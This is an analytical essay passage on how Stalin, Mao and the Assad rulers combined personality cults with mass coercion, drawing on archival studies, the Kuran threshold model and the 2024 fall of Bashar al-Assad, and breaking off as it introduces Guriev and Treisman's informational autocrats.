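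Stalin was also using mass coercion before he ruled alone. *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007) uses secret police archives to describe the campaign that forced peasants into collective farms. In January 1930 the Politburo ordered the destruction of the kulaks, or better-off peasants, as a class, and set a limit of 60,000 executions and camp sentences for those it considered most dangerous. By May the police had shot 18,000 people, imprisoned 47,000 and deported almost 100,000 families. The police counted 13,754 mass demonstrations that year, with some 2.5 million participants, and needed special units and activists from the cities to win what amounted to a civil war.

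No amount of praise for Stalin was likely to persuade these peasants to give up their land and animals. But collectivisation would have needed terror under a collective leadership too. A majority of the Politburo supported the policy, at a time when the Politburo still met regularly and occasionally overrode Stalin.

The balance of power in the Soviet leadership changed after December 1934, when an assassin killed Sergei Kirov, the party chief in Leningrad. Stalin used the murder to justify destroying former opponents, some of whom confessed to invented crimes at show trials in Moscow from 1936. The Politburo stopped holding formal meetings, and Stalin picked small groups to make its decisions. His colleagues called him "master of the house". By most tests he was a personal ruler by early 1937, before the worst of the killing began.

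### The Great Terror of 1937 and 1938

The secret police, by now called the NKVD, had a new head, Nikolai Yezhov. Gregory's *Lenin's Brain* describes a secret telegram Stalin sent on 3 July 1937, which gave sixty-five regions five days to list the enemies "to be shot" and to set up tribunals of three officials, known as troikas. Over the next four weeks Stalin met Yezhov fifteen times. Yezhov then signed Order 00447, which gave each region separate quotas for executions and imprisonment and targeted former kulaks, criminals and "other anti-Soviet elements" (Orton 2023, *NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)*). The troikas approved sentences that police officers had already proposed, without holding trials, and the officers carried them out in secret.

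Yezhov invited regional chiefs to ask for higher quotas, and they competed to do so. The NKVD chief in Western Siberia offered 10,924 executions before the order came out, and Yezhov initially allowed him 5,000. Soviet factory managers, by contrast, usually begged for lower targets. Gregory and his co-authors give these national totals:

| | Executions | Camp or prison terms |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas in the order of July 1937 | 75,950 | 193,000 |
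| Increases approved by the Politburo | 150,500 | 33,250 |
| Increases approved inside the NKVD alone | 129,655 | 170,960 |
| Sentences actually passed | 386,798 | 380,599 |

The police therefore shot five times as many people as Yezhov had first planned. The third row leaves some doubt about how much of this Stalin personally authorised, and he later exploited the doubt to blame Yezhov. But he skipped his usual long southern holiday to supervise the campaign, and he ended it with a single decree in November 1938. In *La Grande Terreur*, a review of a book by the historian Nicolas Werth, Ducoulombier (2009) also stresses that the terror stopped as it had started, by secret order of Stalin and his closest associates. The police would not have stopped so promptly if they had escaped his control.

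Alongside Order 00447, the NKVD ran "national operations" against Poles, Germans, Latvians and other minorities whom it suspected of spying for neighbouring states. It executed 247,175 people and imprisoned 96,556 in these operations, which had no quotas. In the Perm region, it arrested 4,142 people in the German operation, of whom only 390 were German.

The NKVD recorded shooting about 682,000 people in 1937 and 1938. The Dmitriev Affair's *The Great Terror, 1937-1938*, a text adapted from Werth's work, puts arrests at more than 1.5 million in sixteen months, or about one for every hundred people in the country. Ellman (2002), in *Soviet Repression Statistics*, considers the police figures incomplete because they omit some killings and because camp commanders lowered their recorded death rates by releasing prisoners who were about to die. He estimates that repression killed between 950,000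 and 1.2 million people in the two years. The historian Robert Conquest, relying largely on memoirs and personal testimony, had suggested two to three million, but Ellman finds totals that high hard to reconcile with the census and police records.

The elite suffered at a much higher rate than the rest of the population. According to Nikita Khrushchev's secret speech of 1956, the police arrested 1,108 of the 1,966 delegates to the 1934 party congress. They executed 848. In June 1937 they shot Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and seven other senior commanders, and by early 1939 three of the army's five marshals were dead. The historian Roger Reese counts about 34,000 officers dismissed for political reasons in 1937 and 1938, roughly a third of whom were back in service by 1940. Stalin and his closest colleagues signed lists naming some 44,000 people, mostly officials, and marked most of them for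 execution.

Even so, the elite made up a small part of the dead. Roughly nine in ten of the people the NKVD shot were killed under Order 00447 and the national operations. Any explanation of the Great Terror has to cover these victims as well as the elite.

### Why Stalin killed so many

The simplest explanation is that Stalin was removing possible rivals. This fits the delegates and officers well, because the party congress elected the Central Committee, which could in principle dismiss a general secretary, and the officers commanded troops. The men who replaced them were younger and owed their careers to him. He also tested the survivors by having their relatives arrested. After the war, his deputy Vyacheslav Molotov at first refused to vote for his wife's arrest, then gave in and went on serving Stalin.

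But Stalin probably did not need to kill these people to stay in office. Historians have found no convincing evidence that Tukhachevsky, his best-known marshal, was plotting. No regiment tried to save Tukhachevsky or mutinied when he was shot, which shows that Stalin already controlled the army. Stalin could not be sure of that beforehand, however. He faced Wintrobe's dictator's dilemma, and he resolved it by killing loyal people as well as those whose loyalty was in doubt.

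The terror also killed people with no political or military power, such as former kulaks working on building sites in the Urals. Rivalry cannot explain these deaths. Many historians attribute them to the approach of war and Stalin's fear of a fifth column, meaning internal enemies who would help an invader. Molotov defended the terror on these grounds in old age. The timing of the terror fits this explanation, and so do the national operations, which targeted minorities with ties to hostile neighbouring states. In the autumn of 1937 Stalin also deported the Koreans of the Soviet Far East to Central Asia so that they could not spy for Japan.

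Stalin's fear had some basis in what he had done to the countryside. Camp sentences from 1930 were running out, deported families were slipping back to their villages, and in 1937 Yezhov worried that the camps and prisons were releasing some 60,000 people a month. More than half the Russian population said in that year's census that they were religious believers, even after a long campaign against religion. But shooting his own generals made little sense as preparation for an invasion, so the fear of war explains the national operations better than it explains the purge of the army.

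Gregory and his co-authors offer a third explanation, that Stalin deliberately killed too many people because his police could not reliably tell who his enemies were. In their model, a ruler falls if the share of enemies in the population exceeds a threshold θ. The police label each person an enemy or harmless, and are sometimes wrong. If α is the true share of enemies in the population, and q is the share of real enemies among people labelled enemies, the ruler has to remove a fraction (α − θ)/(q − θ) of the population. When the police are less accurate, q is lower and the ruler removes more people.

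In a hypothetical town of 1,800 people, 180 are enemies of the ruler, who feels safe once enemies make up no more than 5 per cent of those left. If the police make no mistakes, he has to remove 95 people. If they classify people correctly nine times in ten, they will label 324 people as enemies, half of them wrongly, and he has to remove 200, of whom 100 are harmless. If they are right eight times in ten, he has to remove 349, of whom 242 are harmless. Insecurity also increases the number removed. With police who are right nine times in ten, a ruler who tolerates only 2 per cent enemies has to remove 300 people instead of 200.

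Some of the evidence fits this well. Kulaks were fairly easy to identify in 1930 because they owned livestock and hired labour. The Politburo complained that year that local officials were seizing ordinary peasants by mistake, and only about a third of those the police arrested went to camps or were shot. In 1937 the figure was 85 per cent. Relatives sent the prosecutor 50,000 to 60,000 letters of protest a month, to little effect. Stalin said that a denunciation was useful even if only 5 per cent of it was true, and Yezhov told his officers that it was "better that ten innocent people should suffer than one spy get away".

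The model shows how a calculating ruler might knowingly kill innocent people, which is also the theme of the published version, *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (2011). It does not establish that Stalin was in danger. Three campaigns in one country are too few for a statistical test, and because the model uses the number of enemies Stalin believed he had, it could fit almost any death toll. Gregory and colleagues also waver on how secure he was, describing him as more dominant in 1937 than in 1930 but also as newly insecure. Their model leaves out the enemies that killing creates, although the embittered survivors of 1930 are central to their explanation of why he struck again.

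The secrecy of the executions suggests that Stalin wanted to eliminate the victims more than to frighten everyone else. Officials told many families that an executed relative was serving ten years without the right to send letters. The purge of the elite probably made Stalin, who was already dominant, impossible to remove. But he seems to have chosen the mass operations when he was already secure, to counter a danger that would have become serious only if he lost a war.

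### Famine and obedience in Ukraine

Terror on this scale might still have helped the ruler by making the survivors obedient. Rozenas and Zhukov tested this in *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty* (2019) with an earlier case, the famine of 1932 to 1934 in Soviet Ukraine, which killed more than three million people, about a tenth of the republic's population. Historians disagree about whether Stalin intended the deaths, but the state's response to the failed harvest was certainly punitive. Agents searched houses for food, officials cut off villages that missed their grain quotas, and new internal passports stopped peasants from leaving to look for food.

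The two researchers compared 386 districts over eight decades. Officials may have been harshest on districts that already disliked Moscow, which could make a simple comparison misleading, so the researchers used differences in the weather. Unusual heat, cold, drought or rain in 1931 and 1932 reduced harvests more in some districts than in others, for reasons unrelated to politics, and more people starved where harvests fell most. The bad weather did not lead people to excuse the government. In a 2017 survey, respondents in the districts with the worst weather were more likely to call the famine a deliberate Soviet attempt to destroy Ukrainians.

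The next table shows the estimated effects of doubling a district's famine death rate. The effects are in standard deviations, which measure how much districts typically differ from one another.

| Period | Moscow's ability to punish | Behaviour measured | Effect of doubling famine deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941–44 | Mostly weak, under German occupation | Opposition to Soviet partisans, judged by the scarcity of their camps | +0.77 |
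| 1946–58 | Strong | Votes against the official candidate | −0.45 |
| 1987–91 | Mostly weak | Anti-Soviet protests | +0.45 |
| 2002–14 | Weak | Votes against pro-Russian parties | +0.36 |

The districts that had starved most were the most obedient when Moscow could punish them and the most hostile when it could not. In 1941 Soviet partisans had the most trouble setting up camps in the worst-hit districts. That effect shrank as the Red Army advanced, because people who knew what the secret police could do changed their behavior before it arrived. By 1944 the effect had reversed, and partisans met less opposition in those districts than elsewhere.

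Other explanations account for parts of this pattern. The scarcity of camps in 1941 could reflect emptier villages with less food to share, but villages do not refill in three years of war. German propaganda might have revived memories of the famine, but Red Army soldiers born in the worst-hit districts, who were mostly out of its reach, also seem to have deserted, defected or been captured more often. This result is statistically weaker than the others. Voting for the only candidate on a ballot that officials could watch is evidence of obedience, and Rozenas and Zhukov claim no more than that.

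The study covers one country, and starvation differs from arrest, so the finding may not apply more widely. If it does, mass repression secures compliance at first but leaves people ready to turn on the state whenever its threats stop being believable. Stalin and his successors would therefore have had to keep up the threat.

### Mao's cult and the attack on the party

Mao had led the Chinese Communist Party since before its victory in 1949. In 1958 he launched the Great Leap Forward, an attempt to industrialise rapidly that led to a famine that killed tens of millions. He remained party chairman, but his colleagues, especially Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, took charge of the recovery. Mao came to suspect that they were undoing his revolution.

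Mao rebuilt his position through the army. In 1959 he had dismissed the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the Great Leap Forward, and replaced him with Lin Biao. Lin made the study of Mao's writings a central part of soldiers' training. In 1964 the army's political department issued the troops a pocket collection of quotations, later known abroad as the Little Red Book, and printers eventually produced more than a billion copies. Schools and factories were told to learn from the army, so the cult spread from soldiers to civilians. In January 1965 Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that Khrushchev, whose colleagues had recently removed him, had probably fallen because he had no cult of personality.

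Mao's cult gave him a following outside the party hierarchy that he could use against it. In August 1966 he wrote a wall poster calling on people to "bombard the headquarters", and appeared before a million students in Tiananmen Square. By late November about eleven million had come to Beijing to see him, travelling free by rail. Students formed bands of Red Guards who beat teachers, ransacked homes and humiliated people from formerly wealthy families. *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966-1969* (Walder, 2017) describes how the factions that attacked local officials gained strength after Mao openly backed them in October, and how industrial workers joined the rebellion in late November.

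The rebels brought down most of the country's local governments in about three months. Walder (2014), in *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971*, collected the published histories of 2,213 cities and counties. Rebels seized power in just under half of them in January 1967, and in more than three-quarters by the end of March. Liu lost all his posts and died in custody in 1969. Stalin had needed the secret police to destroy his party's elite, whereas Mao got students and factory workers to do much of this work.

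The Red Guards could act because neither the police nor the army stopped them. Mao had trusted generals reinforce the Beijing garrison in May 1966, before he moved against Liu Shaoqi. In August the central leadership forbade the police to suppress the student movement, and the army also had orders to stay out. A few hundred police in each city could have scattered the first Red Guards. Mao's cult drew the crowds, but they also needed the protection that his authority over the armed forces gave them.

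During the Cultural Revolution, devotion to Mao did not make his followers obey him or even agree with one another. According to Tufts University's account of the violence, scholars trace much of the early fighting to social and political inequalities among the students. Rival factions all claimed to be defending Mao and quoted him against one another, and they were fighting with captured rifles and artillery by the summer of 1967.

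### How soldiers restored order

Mao called in the army at the end of January 1967, and by the end of March soldiers had intervened in 70 per cent of the localities in Walder's data. They were supposed to support the rebels, but commanders had to choose between rebel factions, and many preferred the more orderly ones. In July 1967 soldiers and workers in Wuhan seized two of Mao's envoys, including the minister of public security. Mao was staying in the city at the time and hurriedly flew to Shanghai. The local commander submitted within days, and Mao did not have him executed.

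The permanent solution was a new set of local governments, called revolutionary committees, in which army officers sat with selected rebels and surviving party officials. Only 18 per cent of localities had one at the end of 1967, but more than 90 per cent did by November 1968. In July 1968 Mao summoned the Red Guard leaders of Beijing's universities and told them that he himself was behind the move to suppress them. Soldiers and workers' teams occupied the campuses, and the state sent millions of students to live in the countryside.

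Most of the killing came after this point. The new committees ran a campaign called Cleansing the Class Ranks to hunt for hidden spies and class enemies. Their prisoners died by execution, under interrogation and by suicide. Walder could link 176,226 deaths recorded in the local histories to particular kinds of event.

| Cause | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities | 130,378 | 74% |
| of which Cleansing the Class Ranks | 96,109 | 55% |
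| Fighting between rebel factions | 30,937 | 18% |
| Other actions by rebels, including Red Guards | 6,109 | 3% |
| Unclear | 8,802 | 5% |

These are only the deaths that local editors chose to print. In seventeen localities outside the Guangxi region for which Walder also had internal records, the published histories gave on average 27 per cent of the true number. He corrected for such gaps and concluded that between 1.1 and 1.6 million people probably died from 1966 to 1971, and that another 22 to 30 million suffered beatings, imprisonment, dismissal or some other persecution. The share of deaths attributed to the authorities looks more reliable than the total. Official accounts after Mao's death emphasised the chaos the rebels had caused, so the editors had little reason to exaggerate the role of soldiers and officials.

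*The Cultural Revolution in the Countryside*, an earlier study by Walder and Yang Su, found a similar pattern in rural areas. It estimates that between 750,000 and 1.5 million people died there, most of them after the rebellion had ended. The pattern also varied greatly by region. *Agents of Disorder*, a Times Higher Education review of Walder's later book, notes that many areas escaped killings until late 1967, and that the exceptional slaughter in Guangxi shaped ideas about the whole country.

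Liu had already fallen, so Mao did not need these deaths to defeat him. But Mao still needed somebody to restore order, and the officers and officials who took over locally had their own reasons to be ruthless because they were new, insecure and eager to prove their loyalty. Mao approved of the campaign, but much of its violence helped them keep power more directly than it helped him.

### A secret police and a mass following

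Stalin's method was easier to control than Mao's. The police answered to him and could start killing on a set date, report their totals and stop when he told them to. He kept them obedient by purging their leaders, so each new chief knew what had happened to the last. Yezhov had his predecessor, Genrikh Yagoda, arrested and shot, and was later arrested and shot himself.

Mao's following was enormous, took few resources to mobilize, and was less lethal than Stalin's Terror. By Walder's figures, about two in every thousand Chinese died in the Cultural Revolution, compared with five to seven in every thousand Soviet citizens during the Great Terror. But Mao couldn't direct the crowds precisely or call them off. When he wanted them to stop, he had to send soldiers, which made him dependent on the army and on Lin Biao, whom he named as his successor in 1969. His popularity replaced coercion while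 he attacked the party, but controlling the crowds afterwards took more coercion than he had needed before.

### The four questions for Stalin and Mao

Stalin could not collectivise agriculture without coercing the peasants. He then chose to coerce nearly everyone else, from the Politburo down. He used surprisingly few agents for this. Historians put the NKVD's state security branch at roughly 25,000 officers in 1937, or about one for every 6,500 people, though ordinary police, border troops and camp guards added many more. The security officers managed by setting quotas, skipping trials and relying on denunciations and forced confessions.

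The cult helped Stalin escape blame, but it did not reduce the force he needed. Many people wrote to him for help, believing he did not know what the police were doing, much as Germans had excused Hitler. Russians still call the terror the *Yezhovshchina*, after Yezhov. The great shock was the German invasion of June 1941. Stalin withdrew to his country house as the front collapsed, and one of his colleagues later recalled that he seemed to expect arrest when they arrived. They asked him to lead a war cabinet instead. After years of purges, none of them had an independent base from which to replace him, and the country was fighting to survive.

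Stalin's death in March 1953 was a better test of whether the state had needed terror on the scale he used. Within weeks his heirs amnestied more than a million prisoners. In June they had generals arrest Lavrenty Beria, the last of his police chiefs, and in 1956 Khrushchev denounced Stalin's cult of personality. The Soviet Union lasted another thirty-five years without mass terror. But its people remembered the 1930s, and the government was still willing to use lethal force, as when soldiers fired on strikers at Novocherkassk in 1962.

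Mao had to coerce first his own colleagues and then the followers he had used against them. Millions of unpaid young people carried out the early coercion. The army then assigned about 2.8 million soldiers, roughly one for every 260 Chinese people, to run civilian life and restore order. Mao's cult allowed him to overthrow much of his own party from outside, which Stalin's cult never made possible.

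Popular support protected Mao less well against the military. In September 1971 Lin Biao died in a plane crash in Mongolia while fleeing China, after what the government described as a plot to kill Mao. Many Chinese later recalled this as the moment they stopped believing, since Mao had chosen Lin himself, but Mao stayed in power until he died in September 1976. Four weeks after his death, his successor and the senior generals used Mao's own bodyguard unit to arrest his widow, Jiang Qing, and her three closest allies, and no crowd came out to defend them.

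## Syria under the Assads

Syria is a better test of what public veneration achieves without belief than Stalin's Soviet Union or Mao's China, where each ruler had millions of sincere admirers. Few Syrians seem to have believed the praise they gave Hafez al-Assad, who ruled from 1970 to 2000, but they kept giving it. His son Bashar inherited the cult and a very large security apparatus. He survived a mass uprising and thirteen years of civil war, then lost the country in eleven days in 2024, when his soldiers stopped fighting.

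Hafez was an air force officer and defence minister. He belonged to the Alawites, a religious minority that made up about a tenth of the population. In November 1970 he took power from his colleagues in the ruling Ba'ath Party in a bloodless coup, and he kept his main rival, Salah Jadid, in prison until Jadid died in 1993.

### Acting as if

State media called Hafez al-Assad the "father", the "gallant knight" and the country's "premier pharmacist". In *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), the political scientist Lisa Wedeen asks why a government would spend scarce money on claims that most Syrians, including the officials who wrote them, did not believe.

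Wedeen argues that the cult could produce obedience without belief. Syrians acted "as if" they revered Assad. They hung his picture in their shop windows, held up placards that together formed his face, and signed oaths in blood. Each act showed onlookers that one more person was complying, and made that person complicit in intimidating his neighbours. In *Ambiguities after Asad*, Wedeen (2000) adds that absurd claims worked especially well. A man who calls the president a capable general may mean it, but one who calls him a great pharmacist is almost certainly obeying, so onlookers can see how much the government is able to demand.

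Wedeen spent about two and a half years in Syria between 1985 and 1996 and interviewed more than 100 people, from senior officials to peasants and dissidents. Her article *Acting “As If”* (1998) opens with a story about an officer who visited a regiment and ordered the soldiers to recount their dreams. One said he had seen the leader's image in the sky and climbed a ladder of fire to kiss it. Others described similar dreams. Then a soldier she calls M said he had dreamed that his mother was a prostitute in the officer's bedroom. M was beaten and discharged, and later explained that he had meant his country was a whore. Wedeen heard the story from a close friend of M's, so it may have been embellished.

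Wedeen also collected jokes, cartoons and television comedies that mocked official language, some of which the censors had allowed. Sharing a joke showed Syrians that other people disbelieved too, which made them less isolated, but it also reminded them that everyone was obeying anyway. Her interviews are good evidence of how people performed loyalty and what they said in private to a foreigner they trusted, but not of what share of the population privately admired Assad.

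### The memory of Hama

Syrians also had a simpler reason to obey, which was fear of being killed. In February 1982 the Muslim Brotherhood led a revolt in Hama, a city of about 250,000 people. The army and the Defence Companies, a force commanded by Assad's brother Rifaat, besieged the city for several weeks. They destroyed whole districts and killed perhaps 10,000 to 25,000 people, though some estimates are much higher. By Wedeen's own account, the cult's language spread from the Ba'ath Party into ordinary life only after Hama and after Rifaat's attempt to seize power in 1984, so people who held up placards in 1985 already knew what had happened to those who resisted.

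Wedeen accepts that force mattered. She argues that the cult itself spread "credible threats of punishment", and that by the 1990s it had "effectively displaced, although not replaced" imprisonment and torture. In December 1995, for example, the government released about 1,200 political prisoners on condition that they sign an oath of loyalty. But arrests may instead have fallen because the people the police would have arrested were dead, abroad or too frightened to act. Wedeen cannot separate the two explanations from her fieldwork, because Syrians lived with the cult and the fear at the same time.

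Later events suggest that the cult had little hold of its own. When rebels drove the security forces out of Raqqa in March 2013, residents pulled down a statue of Hafez almost immediately. The cult probably made supervision easier, since a policeman could spot a reluctant shopkeeper by his bare window, but it does not seem to have let Assad employ fewer policemen. The journalist Alan George, in *Syria: Neither Bread nor Freedom* (2003), put the full-time staff of the intelligence agencies at about 65,000, or one for every 257 Syrians. Relative to population, that was about thirty-five times the Gestapo's figure for 1937. The comparison is rough, because the Syrian figure covers several agencies and the German one leaves out the block wardens, but Syria was clearly not lightly policed.

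### How one person can turn calm into revolt

People who dislike a ruler may obey him for decades and then stop within weeks. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) tries to explain why such revolts surprise almost everyone. His main example is Iran. In September 1977 a CIA study found the shah's position very secure, and sixteen months later he fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. That December his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

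In Kuran's model, each person has a private preference x between 0, complete support for the government, and 1, complete support for the opposition. In public he has to pick a side. If he expects a share S of the population to side with the opposition, he joins it when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

Here F(S) is what a person gains from others by being a known opponent, and f(1 − S) is what he gains by being a known supporter. Each rises with the number of people on that side. N is his satisfaction from being honest about his views. The model leaves out any hope of improving the country, because one person's choice hardly affects the outcome. Because both gains depend on what others do, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must openly oppose the ruler before he does. Granovetter (1978) had already used thresholds in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* to explain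 why similar crowds behave very differently.

In a hypothetical town of ten people, anyone who protests alone expects a punishment of 10 units, and the punishment falls by one unit for each person already on the street. People join once the punishment is no greater than their discomfort at pretending to support the government. The angriest person's discomfort is 10, so he goes out alone. Two others have a discomfort of 8 and each wait for two people to go first. The remaining seven have discomforts from 7 down to 1 and wait for between three and nine people. Nobody follows him, and the police take him away.

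Now suppose a policeman slaps one of the two people who were waiting for two others to protest, and the victim's discomfort rises from 8 to 9. He now needs only one person to go before him, so he joins the first protester. That makes two, which is enough to bring out the next person, and eventually all ten are on the street.

| Situation | How many others each person waits for | Final number of protesters |
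|---|---|---|
| Before the slap | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| After the slap | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| After the slap, if the punishment for protesting alone is 11 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0 |
| If everyone has a discomfort of 9 and the punishment is 10 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

The town in the last row is the most discontented, but it stays completely calm because nobody will go first. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) note in *Threshold Models Revised* that a group can mobilise fully even though its members are on average much less interested in taking part than those of a group that stays at home. The third row shows why a ruler may need less force than his unpopularity would suggest. He only has to deter the first one or two people, and the rest will stay at home too. But he cannot see the thresholds, so he doesn't know whether one small provocation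 would start a revolt.

Crowds can grow in roughly this way. Brichoux and Johnson (2002), in *The Power of Commitment in Cooperative Social Action*, describe how the opposition leader Agapito Aquino asked people in Manila to come and protect a group of rebel soldiers on the night of 22 February 1986. He began with six followers at eleven o'clock and had 10,000 people by a quarter to twelve, most of whom belonged to no political organisation.

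The model has weaknesses as an explanation of particular revolts. Nobody can measure thresholds beforehand, and afterwards a historian can find thresholds that fit whatever happened. Kuran accepts the first point, and in *Now out of Never* (1991) he predicts that revolutions will continue to surprise the world. Brichoux and Johnson also object that the citizens in Kuran's model can see what everyone else is doing. In their simulation, people see only their neighbours, and protest often dies out unless a few activists keep protesting whatever others do.

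Their other criticism matters more for Syria. They side with the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who argued that East Europeans in 1989 already knew their governments were unpopular and learned from one another's protests that those governments might give in. If Wedeen is right about the jokes, Syrians too had long known that their neighbours disbelieved. In early 2011 they watched the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt fall, which gave them a reason to think that protest could work, though it taught them nothing new about Bashar al-Assad. In March, after police in the southern town of Daraa arrested and tortured schoolboys for painting slogans on a wall, crowds protested there and then across the country.

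### What false praise reveals

Crabtree, Kern and Siegel (2020), in *Cults of personality, preference falsification, and the dictator’s dilemma*, argue that a ruler who makes everyone praise him may still learn something useful about the people he is thinking of appointing, even though he seems to be worsening the dictator's dilemma that Wintrobe described. False praise is unpleasant to give, but less so for loyal people, who mean more of it, and for unscrupulous people, who are not troubled by lying, and a ruler can use both.

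Suppose that a post in the security service is worth 10 units to each of three candidates. The ruler demands extravagant public praise, which reduces that value by 2 units for an admirer, 2 for a careerist who despises the ruler but lies easily, and 12 for a sceptic with a conscience. The sceptic would be worse off taking the post, so he withdraws, much as M in effect did when he refused to invent a flattering dream, and the ruler avoids hiring a man who might refuse to torture prisoners.

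The ruler still doesn't know which of the other two is the admirer and which is the careerist. This may not matter when he needs someone to run an interrogation centre, and the careerist may even be better at it. It matters a great deal in a crisis, because the careerist will leave as soon as he expects the ruler to lose. Crabtree and colleagues write about people competing for positions in the regime, so their model does not explain why shopkeepers had to hang up portraits. It does fit Wedeen's evidence about officials and officers well, and it implies that a cult can fill a government with obedient, ruthless people without making them loyal.

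### Why most officers stayed loyal in 2011

Syria had at least eight successful coups between 1949 and 1970, but none in the fifty-four years after Hafez took power, because he built his forces to prevent them. Four main intelligence agencies watched the public, the army and one another. Relatives and trusted Alawites commanded the best-equipped units, including the Republican Guard and the Fourth Armoured Division, which Bashar's brother Maher controlled in practice. Most conscripts, like most Syrians, were Sunni Muslims. Sunni officers who had defected told the political scientist Hicham Bou Nassif that Alawites made up at least 80 per cent of each graduating class at the military academy. The defectors had grievances and may have exaggerated, but other accounts also describe an officer corps dominated by Alawites.

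In 2011 the Tunisian and Egyptian armies let their presidents fall, and their generals could expect to keep their careers. Alawite officers in Syria could not expect the same. Many had taken part in repression, and they feared that the Sunni majority would take revenge on their families. That fear had some basis. In March 2025, after former regime fighters attacked the new government's forces, armed men killed about 1,400 people on the coast, most of them Alawite civilians, according to a United Nations inquiry.

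Officers also had a lot to lose materially. The researcher Kheder Khaddour describes a military suburb near Damascus where officers could buy subsidised flats. Their families depended on the regime for their homes and lived apart from other Syrians. Supervision also discouraged troops from leaving, since intelligence agents served in the units and soldiers who refused to fire on crowds risked being shot.

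Tens of thousands of soldiers deserted, and the army of about 220,000 shrank by roughly half within two years. But the deserters left alone or in small groups, and no full brigade changed sides. When Manaf Tlass, a Sunni general in the Republican Guard and a friend of Bashar's, defected in July 2012, he left without his troops. Bashar coped by moving his most reliable units from city to city and keeping many of the rest in barracks.

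Bashar's reliable units were too few to win the war. In a speech in July 2015 he admitted that the army was short of men and had to give up some areas to hold others. Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, and other fighters organised by Iran were already doing much of the ground fighting for him, and that September Russia began bombing his opponents. With their help he recovered most of the large cities. By the time a ceasefire froze the front lines in March 2020, he owed his position largely to coercion by foreign forces he did not command.

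### Eleven days in 2024

Most foreign governments thought Bashar had won, and the Arab League readmitted Syria in May 2023. On 27 November 2024 Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that governed part of the north-west, and several allied groups attacked towards Aleppo. The government had taken more than four years to recover the whole city during the war, and lost it in about three days. Hama fell on 5 December after serious fighting. Homs fell on the night of 7 December with very little fighting. By the next morning rebels were in Damascus, Bashar was on his way to Moscow, and soldiers had left their uniforms and weapons by the roads.

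Poverty is one explanation for the army's collapse. Ordinary soldiers earned at most a few tens of dollars a month, and the army had kept some conscripts for many years beyond their normal term. Other soldiers bribed their officers to let them stay at home, so many units were much smaller than their official strength. On 4 December Bashar raised career soldiers' pay by half, but it was too late to matter. Bad pay explains why the army was weak but not why it collapsed that week, since pay had been bad for years, although nobody had seriously tested the front since 2020.

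The weakness of Bashar's patrons fits the timing much better. Russia was using most of its forces in Ukraine. Israel had killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in September and much of the group's command over the autumn, and had repeatedly bombed Iranian officers in Syria. The attack on Aleppo began on the day a ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah took effect. As these allies weakened, the army lost many of its best assault troops and some of the officers who coordinated its operations. But Russian aircraft still bombed the advancing rebels, and the army outnumbered them on paper. The loss of foreign help does not by itself explain why soldiers would abandon a city before the enemy arrived.

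The speed of the collapse suggests that soldiers were also reacting to one another. In Kuran's model, people join a revolt once enough others have, and the same reasoning applies to desertion. A soldier who runs away alone may be caught and shot, but if his whole unit is leaving, he is safer going with it than staying to fight without support. After Aleppo fell, every garrison had reason to doubt that the next one would hold. The rebels made leaving safer by promising not to harm soldiers who laid down their arms. Reuters reported that on 7 December Bashar told about thirty military and security chiefs that Russian help was coming, hours before he fled without telling most of his aides.

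These explanations support one another. Low pay and the absence of allies brought many soldiers close to leaving, and the fall of Aleppo persuaded them that others would leave too. The evidence on what soldiers believed comes mainly from interviews after the defeat, when they had good reason to say that others had fled first. Even so, low pay alone would more likely have caused a steady trickle of desertions than a collapse in eleven days. The army's units dissolved under their commanders, without the commanders jointly refusing orders as Bangladesh's had done that August.

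### The four questions in Syria

Hafez first had to coerce his rivals in the party and the army, and then the Muslim Brotherhood. From 1980, membership in the Brotherhood carried the death penalty. After the Hama massacre of 1982, he could control most other Syrians with threats. Bashar faced a much larger opposition in 2011 and turned to mass terror, using sieges, bombing, and torture in prisons such as Saydnaya. The United Nations estimates that the war killed more than 300,000 civilians in its first ten years.

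In 2011 the Assads had well over 300,000 people in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, or more than one for every 70 Syrians. That was enough to prevent a coup, but Bashar could trust too few of them to defeat a national revolt.

The Assads' personality cult showed who obeyed and made it risky to refuse. It may have made many arrests unnecessary in the 1990s, and it helped the Assads pick out officials who would do as they were told. But it did not give conscripts a reason to risk their lives. During the war, soldiers painted a blunter slogan, "Assad or we burn the country," on the walls of towns they had captured.

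The regime survived the shocks of 1982 and 1984 because enough of its troops obeyed Hafez, and it survived 2011 because its core officers stayed and foreigners replaced those who left. Hafez's death in 2000 caused no crisis. Wedeen took the peaceful succession as a sign that the cult still worked, though the generals may have preferred Bashar to a fight among themselves. In 2024 Bashar left the country without giving a speech, and his prime minister stayed in Damascus to hand over the government.

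## Rule by managed information, from Singapore to Hungary

The Assads made Syrians recite praise that few believed. The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman describe a newer kind of ruler, the informational autocrat, who wants people to sincerely believe he is competent and avoids frightening them. Their examples include Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore, Alberto Fujimori in Peru, Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Viktor Orbán in Hungary. If they are right, popular support can replace most of the violence that earlier dictators used, as long as the ruler controls what the public hears. Orbán lost an election in April 2026 and left office peacefully, so Hungary is a recent test of how long such support lasts.

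### How the theory works

In *Informational Autocrats* (2019), Guriev and Treisman model a ruler who is either competent or incompetent. Everyone prefers a competent ruler because people on average live better under him. Ordinary citizens cannot observe competence directly, so they infer it from their living standards, state propaganda and independent media reports. A small informed elite, mostly educated people, knows whether the ruler is competent. The elite cannot remove him, but it can tell the public, who will overthrow him if they conclude that he is incompetent.

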